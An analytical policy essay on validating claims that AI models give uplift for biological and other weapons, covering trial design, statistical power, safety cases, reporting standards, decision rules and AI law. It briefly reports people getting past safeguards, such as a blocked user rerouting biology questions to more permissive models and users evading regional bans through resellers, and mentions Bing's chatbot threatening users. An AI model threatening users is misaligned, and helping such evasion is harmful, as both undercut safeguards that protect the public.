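Measurements of components can look alarming or reassuring without validating or refuting the claim about combined misuse. In the study behind *A Threshold Exceedance Framework*, the share of the model's instruction that experts judged to be as good as a specialist teacher's ranged across the four CBRN domains from 19 percent in biology to 69 percent in chemistry. But the radiological domain was the only one where people with access to the model wrote plans that were enough better to meet the study's definition of material uplift. After the developer added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds on retesting.

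Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A written quiz about cooking has poor construct validity as a test of whether someone can cook. A trial with poor construct validity can be flawless in every other way and still give, in the words of *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, "a credible answer to the wrong question". In the four-domain study, each plan's score was based on four to six expert ratings. These included the plan's chance of success, but nobody carried out the plans, so the study measured expert opinion about success.

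External validity is whether a result holds for other people, places, tasks and AI systems. Paid volunteers in a well-equipped laboratory differ from attackers in many ways, so a result about them applies to attackers only if those differences don't matter much. Improving one kind of validity doesn't repair the other. A realistic laboratory exercise with the wrong participants has the same weakness as a written test with the right ones, because both measure something other than attackers' ability to carry out the real task.

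Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to check a proxy task. Researchers would describe many tasks on a common set of dimensions, calculate how similar they are, and test whether performance on the proxy predicts performance on similar safe tasks. They suggest requiring the proxy to explain more than a quarter of the variation in results (an R² above 0.25) on tasks not used to fit the prediction. This would be better than the usual practice of asserting that a task is realistic. But the threshold is low, since up to three-quarters of the variation could remain unexplained, and predicting performance on the dangerous task from the nearest safe one would still be an extrapolation.

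They also suggest predicting uplift for new models from benchmark scores, so that researchers could save large trials for spot checks. Researchers would need many comparable trials to fit a formula for this, and few exist. The results so far are also discouraging. OpenAI's o3 outscored most virologists on a written test, but the Active Site trial found no clear uplift on its main outcome from models of roughly similar ability.

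### How many people a test needs

The size of effect in the claim largely determines the size of the trial. Researchers usually plan for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. They also usually use a two-sided 5 percent test, which gives a false alarm in one trial in 20 if AI makes no difference. With those conventions, and success rates p₁ without AI and p₂ with it, a standard approximation is:

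people per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 5 to 25 percent, this gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.04, or about 46 people per group. For a rise from 5 to 10 percent, it gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025, or about 430. The smaller rise would still double the number of successful attackers, but a trial needs more than nine times as many people to detect it.

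| Standard of evidence | Rise from 5% to 25% | Rise from 5% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% power, 5% test | 46 per group | 430 per group |
| 95% power, 5% test | 76 per group | 715 per group |
| 80% power, 0.5% test | 78 per group | 730 per group |

The Active Site trial had groups of 76 and 77 people. A trial of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from a 5 percent baseline to about 20 percent. At the same cost per person, a trial with two groups of 430 would cost nearly $11 million. The four-domain study had 527 participants, but dividing them by domain and by access to the model left only 35 to 49 in each group. Its expert ratings provide more information per person than a pass or fail result, so the table doesn't apply to it directly. OpenAI's early study divided 100 people into four groups, and the laboratory pilots had ten participants or fewer.

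Testing a claim about a combination takes even more people. Suppose 5 percent of people succeed with only the internet, 10 percent with either one of two tools and 25 percent with both. Showing that both tools beat one takes about 97 people per group. Adding the two tools' separate gains would predict 15 percent success with both. Showing that the combination beats that prediction, and so that the capabilities are "more than the sum of their parts", takes about 325 people in each of four groups, or 1,300 in total.

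The lower rows of the table reflect a disagreement about which error is worse. Vaccaro and colleagues want 95 percent power because they consider overlooking a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. Their example of the smallest effect worth detecting is a fivefold gain, which from a 5 percent baseline is the rise to 25 percent. *Principles and Guidelines* calls for a P value below 0.005 for any new claim about AI's impact, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. A screening test before release should miss as little as possible, while a claim that AI has a certain effect should meet the stricter P value, though trials rarely have enough participants to meet either standard.

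The same disagreement affects how researchers handle multiple comparisons. The four-domain study used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted rate of false alarms by the number of comparisons, so a 5 percent limit becomes 0.25 percent for each of 20 comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this can hide real risks and want researchers to report both corrected and uncorrected results. Under the study's rule, AI provided material uplift only if it helped people both write a plan from scratch and improve an existing one, though an attacker needs only one of these. In the chemical domain, the model helped people improve the operational side of existing plans, but this did not count as material uplift.

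A finding of no significant difference doesn't establish that AI is harmless, so Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, which check whether the data exclude an effect as large as a limit set in advance. If the success rate were 5 percent with or without AI, ruling out a rise of five percentage points would take about 235 people per group. The Active Site result rules out a rise of seven points but not one of five.

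The scheme's preferred measure, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, can mislead in small trials. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which the scheme treats as a sign of an entirely new capability. But if 2 percent of people could succeed unaided, a comparison group of 40 would contain no successes about 45 percent of the time. A single lucky success in the AI group would then trigger the scheme's most serious warning.

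*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* rejects this approach. After trying out a protocol on volunteers, its researchers concluded that statistical power and formal tests make little sense for uplift studies, which should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. Such description is valuable. The chat transcripts from the Active Site trial showed that the popular explanation of its result was wrong, which a P value could not have done. But detailed descriptions of ten people cannot confirm or refute the quantitative claim that AI raises success from 5 to 25 percent.

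### Standards for reporting

Outsiders can judge a test only if they know how the developer ran it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for how developers should report chemical and biological benchmark results, based on consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Many cover basic details, such as the number of questions, the exact model version and how graders reached their scores. Others bear more directly on validation. A report should explain which threat model a test bears on, what score would "rule in" or "rule out" a worrying capability, and what conditions would falsify the report's conclusions. It should also say whether the developer registered those conditions in advance and describe any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

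*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with this list, which did not exist when the developers wrote the reports. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework*, no single report has met all the criteria. STREAM assesses how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a developer could get a perfect score for an irrelevant benchmark. Its first version covers only benchmarks, apart from preliminary advice on uplift trials in an appendix.

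*Principles and Guidelines* makes 33 recommendations for the trials themselves, including keeping the same model version throughout a study and checking whether people in the comparison group are secretly using AI. It also sets out four levels of checking for a result: researchers can disclose what they did, share their data and materials, have an independent party verify both, or have others repeat the work. Repeating can mean rerunning the same analysis, analysing the same data differently, or running a new trial, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. When researchers reanalysed studies from the social and behavioural sciences, 74 percent of the reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion, but only 34 percent closely matched the original figure. New trials in those fields typically find effects less than half as large as the originals.

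If AI uplift trials are similar, a single trial's estimate could easily be too high or too low. Nobody has yet tested whether following the 33 recommendations makes trials more reliable.

### Testing risk models and safety arguments

Trials cannot measure some of the claim's inputs, such as the number of attackers, so analysts put them into a risk model. The standard way to check such a model is to backtest it, giving it only the information available at a past date and comparing its predictions with what happened next. This is possible in principle for ordinary cybercrime, but participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe warned that sources differ widely on how much damage attacks do. If estimates of last year's losses range from $1 billion to $3 billion, almost any prediction in between will look right.

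A correct total can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose attackers succeed 60 percent of the time, but a model uses a success rate of 30 percent and twice the true number of attackers. The model will match last year's losses but badly overestimate how much AI could add to them, because its success rate could more than triple before reaching 100 percent, while the true rate can't double.

Models of catastrophes can't be backtested because there is no data to compare them with, and waiting for the data would defeat their purpose. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of the model instead. If the model includes an estimate of how much AI helps novices, analysts can compare that estimate with the result of an uplift trial. They need to do this before adding the result to the model, because a result that is already in the model can't be used to test it. Experts made an estimate of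 this kind when they forecast that 27 percent of novices with AI would finish the Active Site tasks, and the trial showed that it was far too high.

Analysts can also vary each input to see where an error would reverse the conclusion and where it would make little difference. This test doesn't show that the model is accurate.

The workshop's most practical idea is a register of assumptions. Each entry would give one assumption, the evidence for it and the analysts' confidence in it, so that people can see which entries a new development undermines. For example, the claim about novices and pathogens might assume, based on a 2025 trial, that handling samples remains a barrier. A successful experiment with automated laboratory equipment would be a reason to reopen that entry at once. Participants generally agreed that events like this should prompt a review, in addition to any scheduled reviews.

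Developers face the same problem when they argue that a system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, for a claim such as "deploying this system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) separates the claim from the confidence people should have in it. A weather forecaster, for example, may claim that a day will be sunny. If such forecasts have come true 19 times in 20, that record supports 95 percent confidence in the claim.

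Barrett and colleagues examined a small fragment of a cyber safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent, 95 percent confidence in the fragment requires about 99.3 percent confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is roughly 0.95. With 90 percent confidence in each, confidence in the fragment falls to 48 percent. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubt about each component and doesn't assume independence, guarantees only 30 percent. They doubt that anyone could reach 99.3 percent on questions about the future, and a full safety case has many more than seven components.

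A developer can ease the difficulty in two ways. It can support one claim with several different lines of evidence, so that the claim still has support if one of them fails. Or it can claim less, for instance that the yearly chance of harm above a stated amount is below some figure, and have more confidence in that claim. Barrett and colleagues found the numbers hard to produce but thought that trying to produce them improved the argument, especially when outsiders were asked to find its flaws.

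### Five biology cases

Observed misuse avoids the proxy problem because it involves real people pursuing their own aims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used its Claude models for research that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic believed no private company had published such evidence before.

| Research | Claude's part in it | Possible innocent explanation |
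|---|---|---|
| A proposal to alter a mosquito-borne virus, for work at a military institute | A safety filter blocked the original requests; later, editorial help with research papers | Similar work can lead to vaccines |
| Planning experiments on bird flu | Weeks of help from the company's weakest models | Such work can help detect dangerous natural strains |
| A grant application about the family of viruses that includes smallpox | A complete draft in about an hour | The proposal focused on weakening a virus |
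| A collection of venom molecules, with software to design new ones | Help in building both | The stated aim was painkillers and other medicines |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Help with the research and with progress reports | The researcher described mainly medical uses |

The cases are good evidence about access. They show that scientists with links to states want American models enough to disguise their identity and location, and that bans don't stop them for long. After Anthropic closed the accounts in the first case, the platform's operator returned within days and routed sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. A threat model based on the assumption that such people give up after one refusal would need to change.

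The five cases are weak evidence for the claim about novices, since they all involved working scientists. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey from the same month in which national security experts saw AI's main danger as lowering barriers for less skilled actors and states. None of the five cases tests the concern about less skilled actors.

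They also don't measure uplift. Anthropic judged from the conversations that Claude's help in the bird flu case was limited and mainly clerical, but there was no comparison with a similar scientist working without Claude. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves time, but the research might have gone ahead without that help.

Attribution is also difficult. Several of the users reached Claude through resellers, and one reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, partly to protect scientists who may have done nothing wrong. That is a fair reason, but without the names, outsiders cannot check whether the company identified anyone correctly.

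The cases are also not a representative sample. Anthropic chose them as notable and says they "aren't typical". It can see only how people use its own models, and it keeps no record of some customers' conversations. People who hide their purpose well are less likely to appear in the report. A search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, which gives some sense of proportion. But the search covered only institutions that Anthropic was already worried about, so it doesn't show how common such research is among other users.

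Intent is the hardest thing to establish. All five users evaded rules that bar whole regions from using Claude, but this is weak evidence of intent because an honest scientist in a blocked region would have to evade them too. If, for example, one in 100 such projects is for weapons, and 90 percent of the weapons projects and 60 percent of the honest ones involve evasion, then evidence of evasion raises the chance that a project is for weapons only from 1 to about 1.5 percent. The link to a military institute, or a request to keep a toxin's identity vague in progress reports, is probably stronger evidence, though secrecy also has commercial and bureaucratic causes.

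Readers of the report have sometimes gone beyond its conclusions. In Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber, a former US assistant defense secretary who saw the report before its release, calls the users "state-sponsored biological weapons developers". Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to make a weapon. Anthropic treats the cases as a sign that states are interested in using Claude for dual-use research, not that an attack aided by Claude is near.

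### Checking a claim without publishing it

The evidence that would let outsiders check a claim, such as the details Anthropic withheld, may also help someone carry out an attack. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave such details out of public reports, give them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. Vaccaro and colleagues want the same institutes to hold study plans in restricted archives and review the methods before data collection begins. A developer could later prove that it had not changed the test to suit the result.

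Jackson and colleagues describe a tiered system in which the public would see the general findings and trusted technical bodies would see detailed scenarios and figures, with access depending on security clearance or legal duties. Some workshop participants thought that the structure of a risk model, meaning its steps and how they connect, is often more useful and less sensitive to share than the numbers. They also wanted legal protection for organisations that report a danger before anyone has a remedy, and a rule barring anyone who has been paid to help a developer from later auditing its model.

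Reviewers with security clearance can still be wrong. The analysts whom Curveball misled about Iraq had access to secret reports, and a small pool of cleared specialists may share the same training and assumptions. What the reviewers see also matters. Two outside experts read Anthropic's report in advance, but reading a report is a much less demanding check than examining the conversations behind it. A useful public statement would disclose the reviewers' names, who chose and paid them, what they examined, what the developer withheld and whether any of them disagreed.

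Independent replication is a stronger check than review, and it doesn't require publication either. A second team could run the restricted protocol with new participants and report only whether the result held. But developers withdraw old models, which makes replication difficult. Unless the developer keeps the tested version available, with its settings and tools, a later team will be testing a different system and won't know whether a different result comes from that change or from an error in the first trial.

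### What nobody can validate

Some parts of the original claim can't be tested by any of these methods, because researchers cannot run the full chain with a real pathogen. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* calls the resulting artificiality an irreducible part of this research. Better proxies can narrow the gap between the experiments and the real chain, but no ethical experiment can measure the remaining gap.

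No trial can measure how many people would want to cause mass harm or how long they would persist. Investigators can count known plots, which gives a minimum for the number of people. A new AI system might also increase that number by making an attack seem feasible to people who had never considered one, and past plots contain no information about those people.

Analysts can't show that a list of routes to harm is complete, because they can only test routes that somebody has thought of. A hundred failed attempts on known routes would lower the estimated risk from those routes, but analysts would still have to use judgment to estimate the chance that an attacker finds another.

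Even a real attack might not settle the question, because even if investigators found an AI system's advice on the attacker's computer, they could not rerun events without it. They could estimate how likely the attacker was to succeed unaided by comparing the attacker's skills with those of people in earlier trials. But with a single case, that estimate would still depend on the proxy tasks used in those trials, which may not resemble a real attack.

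## How should policymakers weigh argument against measurement?

Some claims about AI misuse will never be tested decisively, and others will be only after the model in question is obsolete. Governments still have to decide whether to act on them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Early measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared.

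The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that acting too early can entrench policies that don't work. One possible example from the report is rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computing power when the models answer questions, which these rules do not count. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it does not say how to resolve the dilemma.

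### Two answers

One answer came out of the debate over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of advanced models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That month, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) proposed a compromise between strong regulation of extreme risks and no regulation. They argued that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because major legislation on a poorly understood risk may do more harm than good. They did not define either phrase. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, pointed out that many of the people then calling for evidence-based policy were critics of SB 1047 who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe.

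Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is not a fair sample of the risks. Companies disclose selectively. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers tend to neglect effects that are hard to measure, and a clean record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the 1986 launch that destroyed it. Companies that regulation would affect also pay for much of the research. Casper and colleagues add that five of the 2024 article's 17 signatories had industry affiliations that it did not disclose.

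Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation. They print three unlabelled quotations side by side, from testimony on tobacco in 1965, a paper opposing climate action in 1990 and a letter opposing SB 1047 in 2024, and invite readers to guess which is which. The quotations are strikingly similar, but a call for more evidence can be sound even if other people have made the same call in bad faith.

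The histories of tobacco and climate change are better arguments for making companies disclose what they know than for acting on any particular warning. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recounts that a 1954 study had already found a 52 percent higher death rate among smokers. The tobacco companies were disputing measurements, whereas the question about AI misuse is whether to act before anyone has made them. Climate change is a closer parallel, because scientists predicted the damage before they could detect it. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company stressed uncertainty in public. But those predictions relied on well-tested physics, and nobody has a comparable theory of who will misuse AI.

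Both sides also agree on disclosure. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals, including registration of advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States one.

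Bommasani and colleagues had also asked for more transparency, monitoring of real misuse and study of a possible register of models, although Casper and colleagues found the plan too vague about what regulators should do. The California report, of which Bommasani was a lead writer, brought the two sides closer. It recommends incident reporting, outside assessment and whistleblower protection. It also counts modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, noting that people can predict a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without seeing one explode.

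Process rules also have costs, but Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already promised to do much of what the 15 goals would require. They answer the objection that disclosure leads to heavier regulation by arguing that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded people. That is a good reply as long as officials read the evidence correctly. The remaining disagreement is about substantive rules, especially who should have to prove what when evidence is missing.

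### Marginal risk

A restriction on an AI model is useful only if the model adds to the risk. If attackers could do just as well with a search engine, restricting the model would inconvenience honest users without preventing any attacks. Bommasani and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to measure this added risk, or marginal risk, for every type of misuse, and the California report advises policymakers to make it central to their reasoning.

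In a passage that Casper and colleagues quote, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI". Marginal risk is useful to know, but if governments must understand it first, they may be unable to act on a warning in time. A trial to measure it may need hundreds of people per group, and developers decide who gets access to a model before release. Casper and colleagues note that any forecast of future marginal risk will be partly speculative.

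Ignoring marginal risk would be just as bad as demanding proof of it, because any model that repeats a dangerous fact from a library book would then look like a threat. A reasonable compromise is to require an explicit estimate of the marginal risk, with reasons but not proof, before restricting a model.

Policymakers can justify some defences without evidence that AI adds risk. Screening synthetic DNA orders, for example, can stop an attacker whether or not AI helped with the plan. A government that doubts AI adds any risk could still favour screening if it thinks the existing risk is high enough.

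### When acting pays

A simple rule shows how strong an argument has to be. Let C be the cost of a safeguard, H the harm it is meant to prevent, s the share of that harm it would avert, and p the probability that the AI system will lead to the harm if nobody adds the safeguard. On average, acting pays if:

p × s × H > C

Suppose the safeguard costs 1, the harm would cost 50 and the safeguard would avert 40 percent of it. If the threat is real, the safeguard is worth 0.4 × 50, or 20. Acting is therefore worthwhile if the probability that the threat is real is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5 percent. A policymaker who thinks the threat has only a 10 percent chance of being real should still act.

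The answer depends heavily on the other inputs.

| Change to the example | Acting pays above |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The safeguard averts 10 percent of the harm | 20% |
| Blocked research raises the cost from 1 to 3 | 15% |
| Blocked research also weakens defences, so the net share averted is 30 percent | 20% |
| The harm is 500 instead of 50 | 0.5% |

Safeguards can slow research, and this harm is easy to overlook because people don't notice when a vaccine arrives later than it could have. A safeguard in biology may even block work on treatments for the disease that people fear. Policymakers can therefore accept a weaker argument for a safeguard that blocks only a narrow set of requests, or lets verified scientists through, than for one that makes the model useless for biology.

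Timing also matters. Suppose p is 10 percent, and a trial will soon reveal for certain whether the threat is real. If it is, the harm has a one in ten chance of occurring before the result arrives. A temporary safeguard would cost 0.1 until the result arrives, while a permanent one commits the government to the full cost of 1.

| Choice | Net benefit if the threat is real | Net benefit if it is not | Average |
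|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent safeguard now | 19 | −1 | 1.0 |
| Temporary safeguard now, dropped if the trial is reassuring | 19 | −0.1 | 1.81 |
| No safeguard until the result | 17 | 0 | 1.7 |

The permanent safeguard passes the 5 percent test, but waiting is still better here because the government avoids the safeguard's cost if the threat turns out not to exist. If the chance that the harm comes before the result were 60 percent instead of 10, the average for waiting would fall to 0.7 and the permanent safeguard would be better than waiting. The temporary safeguard is best in both cases.

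This example assumes that the trial is never wrong and that a temporary measure is easy to end. In practice, trials are less conclusive, and measures become harder to end as they acquire staff, budgets and defenders. The example's reasoning also applies to decisions by developers. A company that keeps a model's weights private can publish them later, but it can't recall them once people have downloaded them. Keeping them private for a while is reversible, so it needs less evidence than a permanent ban on publishing them.

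### Why an invented probability can justify anything

If the harm is large enough, the rule justifies almost any safeguard. For a harm of 10 million deaths, it favors acting whenever the probability is above one in 4 million. Nobody can show that a one-in-a-million estimate is wrong, so an advocate could win every argument by making one up. An opponent could do the same by inventing a one-in-a-million chance that the safeguard will delay a cure and cause as many deaths. The rule would then offer no guidance, although both sides could claim that a calculation supported them.

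Policymakers can usefully start from the decision by calculating how likely a threat must be for a safeguard to be worth adopting, then asking whether the evidence supports a probability clearly above that threshold. The weakness of an estimate matters less if the decision would be the same even if the estimate were ten times too high.

Forecasts of biological risk show how this might work. Experts put the chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match leading virologists on a test. Suppose the whole difference of 1.2 percentage points came from AI, and a safeguard would avert 40 percent of that extra risk. The safeguard would be worth its cost if an epidemic did more than about 210 times that cost in damage. If the true difference were a tenth as large, the damage would have to exceed about 2,100 times the cost.

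For an epidemic that did $1 trillion of damage, a safeguard costing $100 million a year would pass both tests, because the damage is 10,000 times the cost. A safeguard costing $1 billion a year would pass only the first. Policymakers could adopt the cheaper safeguard on the existing argument, but they would need better evidence for the more expensive one. This check assumes that the experts are wrong by no more than a factor of ten, and nobody knows whether that is true.

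### What a null result should change

Measurement should be able to overturn an argument, but a reassuring trial, like a red team's failure, counts for little if it had a poor chance of detecting the danger. Suppose policymakers think there is a 30 percent chance that a model gives novices substantial help. A trial with 80 percent power and a 5 percent false alarm rate would find nothing 20 percent of the time if the model helps and 95 percent of the time if it doesn't. After a null result, the chance that the model helps is:

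(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.08

With 20 percent power, the chance would fall only to 27 percent. It would take about nine independent null results from trials this weak to match one from the stronger trial.

These figures are probabilities that the model helps, so they must be converted into probabilities of harm before the decision rule can be applied. If there is a 20 percent chance that harm follows when the model helps, the probability of harm starts at 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percent, just above the 5 percent threshold for acting in the first example. The strong trial's null result lowers it to 1.7 percent, so policymakers should drop the safeguard. The weak trial's null result lowers it only to 5.3 percent, so they should keep it. Two trials reported as finding that AI made no significant difference could therefore justify opposite decisions.

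The Active Site laboratory trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds that a novice would finish the core tasks. Someone who had put the probability of such an effect at 30 percent should have lowered it only to about 22 percent after the null result.

If a developer releases a much better model, the estimate should rise again, though not necessarily to 30 percent, because the trial may also have revealed obstacles unrelated to the model. People who believe a threat is real may be tempted to dismiss every null result as underpowered or out of date. They should have to say in advance what result would change their minds, or they will repeat the mistake of the analysts who treated Iraq's denials as proof of concealment.

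### Safeguards without proof

AI developers have already acted on unproven threats. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, without determining that the model needed them. Its policy required stricter safeguards if a model reached a set level of capability, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below that level. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on the key tests, and Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for the stricter standard.

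The measures were narrow. Automated classifiers checked users' questions and the model's answers, mainly to stop people from extracting long chains of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They were not meant to block single facts that anyone could look up. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights from theft. Anthropic expected the classifiers to need somewhat more computing power and to block some legitimate questions. It also said it might remove or adjust the protections if further tests showed that the model did not need them.

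OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defined that category as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and acknowledged that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the system could do so. The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI gave the same explanation when it applied the category to GPT-5. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the ChatGPT agent decision as an example for other developers.

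These decisions fit the rule reasonably well, because the possible harm was enormous and the safeguards were limited and could be loosened. Both companies still released their models, so neither case shows that the same evidence would have justified the much more burdensome step of withholding one. Later trials of models from that period gave mixed results, but the companies had to decide before those results existed, so the results don't make the precautions a mistake. To judge whether the safeguards were worthwhile, one would also need to know how much legitimate research they blocked.

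Putting the burden of proof on developers also gives them a reason to pay for good tests, because they must keep a safeguard until tests rule out the danger. If they needed a safeguard only after someone proved the danger, they would have a reason not to look for it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer might use the documents in court.

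But a standard that requires developers to rule out the danger can become impossible to meet, as Anthropic itself has warned. In the earlier example, one good trial with a null result leaves an 8 percent chance that the model helps novices. If the limit were 5 percent, the developer would need a second, independent trial with a null result, which would lower the chance to about 2 percent. By the time that trial finished, the developer might have replaced the model. If no achievable test result can justify lifting a safeguard, the developer gains nothing by testing, and the safeguard is permanent in practice.

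### Agreeing on the response in advance

An if-then policy specifies what will happen if a particular piece of evidence appears. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint of this kind that matches possible conditions, such as a new capability or a documented harm, to policy responses. If-then policies are appealing because people who disagree about how likely something is may still agree on what to do if it happens. A sceptic who expects a trial to find nothing gives up little by accepting restrictions that would apply only if it found a large effect.

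If-then thresholds have become popular in biosecurity. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis rather than relying on voluntary safeguards. Participants in the workshops behind RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* strongly supported if-then thresholds and wanted to replace broad hypothetical scenarios with specific, measurable indicators.

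In December 2026, Berke, Haydon and colleagues set out such a framework for RAND in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. They found that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools, and that governments can't respond to a new hazard in anything close to real time under current rules. Their framework links hazardous capabilities and risk thresholds to policy responses, including steps governments can take to prepare before a tool crosses a threshold. Preparation matters because a rule restricting access is useless if nobody has built a system for deciding who should have it.

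A simple rule of this kind could use the previous section's rewritten claim about novices. If at least 25 percent of novices with an AI agent and a biological design tool finish a harmless laboratory exercise, compared with 5 percent of those using internet search, the developers must let only verified scientists use the two together until a repeat trial fails to reproduce the result. Policymakers using this rule would know what to measure, how large an effect matters and how the restriction can end.

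This approach is slow, because the trial might take a year. A benchmark score is available within days but is much weaker evidence of risk. Policymakers could use both. A high score would trigger lighter measures, such as closer monitoring and an immediate trial, and the trial result would trigger the more burdensome restriction. The threshold would still be a judgment, since 25 percent is no more a natural boundary than 20 or 30.

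Anthropic's experience shows how hard such promises are to keep. It published the first policy of this type for advanced AI in September 2023, and 11 other companies followed. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a third version, saying that more than two years of use had revealed shortcomings as well as benefits. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reports that METR's policy director worried that giving up "binary thresholds" could allow risk to rise gradually without any one moment setting off an alarm. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, was more favourable, judging it better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it would not follow in practice.

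A clear threshold is useful only if tests can show which side of it a model is on, and only if the company will accept the consequences of crossing it even though competitors may not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, provides for published risk reports and outside review of them. A report can deal with ambiguous evidence better than a yes-or-no threshold can, but it gives the company more room to argue that a worrying result is acceptable. Governments could keep the advance commitment that a threshold provides by writing the required response into law, which would bind every developer equally.

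### What the law requires

The main laws on advanced AI do not yet do this. They mostly require developers to assess catastrophic risks and disclose what they have done.

| Rules | Status | Evidence that developers must produce |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Duties began in August 2025, with enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | Tests of the model, models and estimates of severe risks, and reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable |
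| California's SB 53 | Signed in September 2025, in effect from January 2026 | A published account of how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk, summaries of its assessments, and reports of serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027 | Similar published safety plans and incident reports |

The Code is a voluntary way for developers to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. According to BISI, the European Commission would gain power to enforce those duties in August 2026. SB 53 is narrower than the bill that Newsom vetoed and relies mainly on transparency. None of the three makes a developer's duties depend on prior proof that its model adds to the risk, so in this respect they are closer to Casper and colleagues' position than to Casado's.

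Policymakers decide which models to cover partly by the computing power used in training. Bommasani and colleagues objected in 2024 that no solid evidence supported the thresholds then in use. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power is a poor guide to danger but defend it for process rules, where a mistake usually leads to some unnecessary paperwork. That defence is convincing for a duty to publish a safety plan, but it would not justify banning a model because of the size of its training run.

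The laws are much less specific about how good the evidence must be. Jackson and colleagues note that SB 53, like the EU rules, largely leaves the methods of risk assessment undefined. A developer could rely on a large trial, a small one or a written argument, and the published documents might look much alike. California can fine a developer that breaks its own published framework, but the developer can change the framework if it publishes its reasons. Without prescribing a method, regulators could require each developer to state the smallest effect its tests were likely to detect, the chance of missing that effect, and the result that would have led it to delay the release.

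## How should unvalidated analysis be labelled?

A label on a published risk assessment could show readers whether the assessment rests on a large trial, a small trial or an argument alone. Intelligence agencies, climate scientists and medical researchers have designed labels for uncertain claims, and psychologists have tested how people read some of these labels.

### What "serious possibility" meant

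Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) describes a US intelligence estimate from March 1951, which concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of policy planning at the State Department asked Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had in mind when they agreed to the wording, and their answers ran from 20 to 80 percent.

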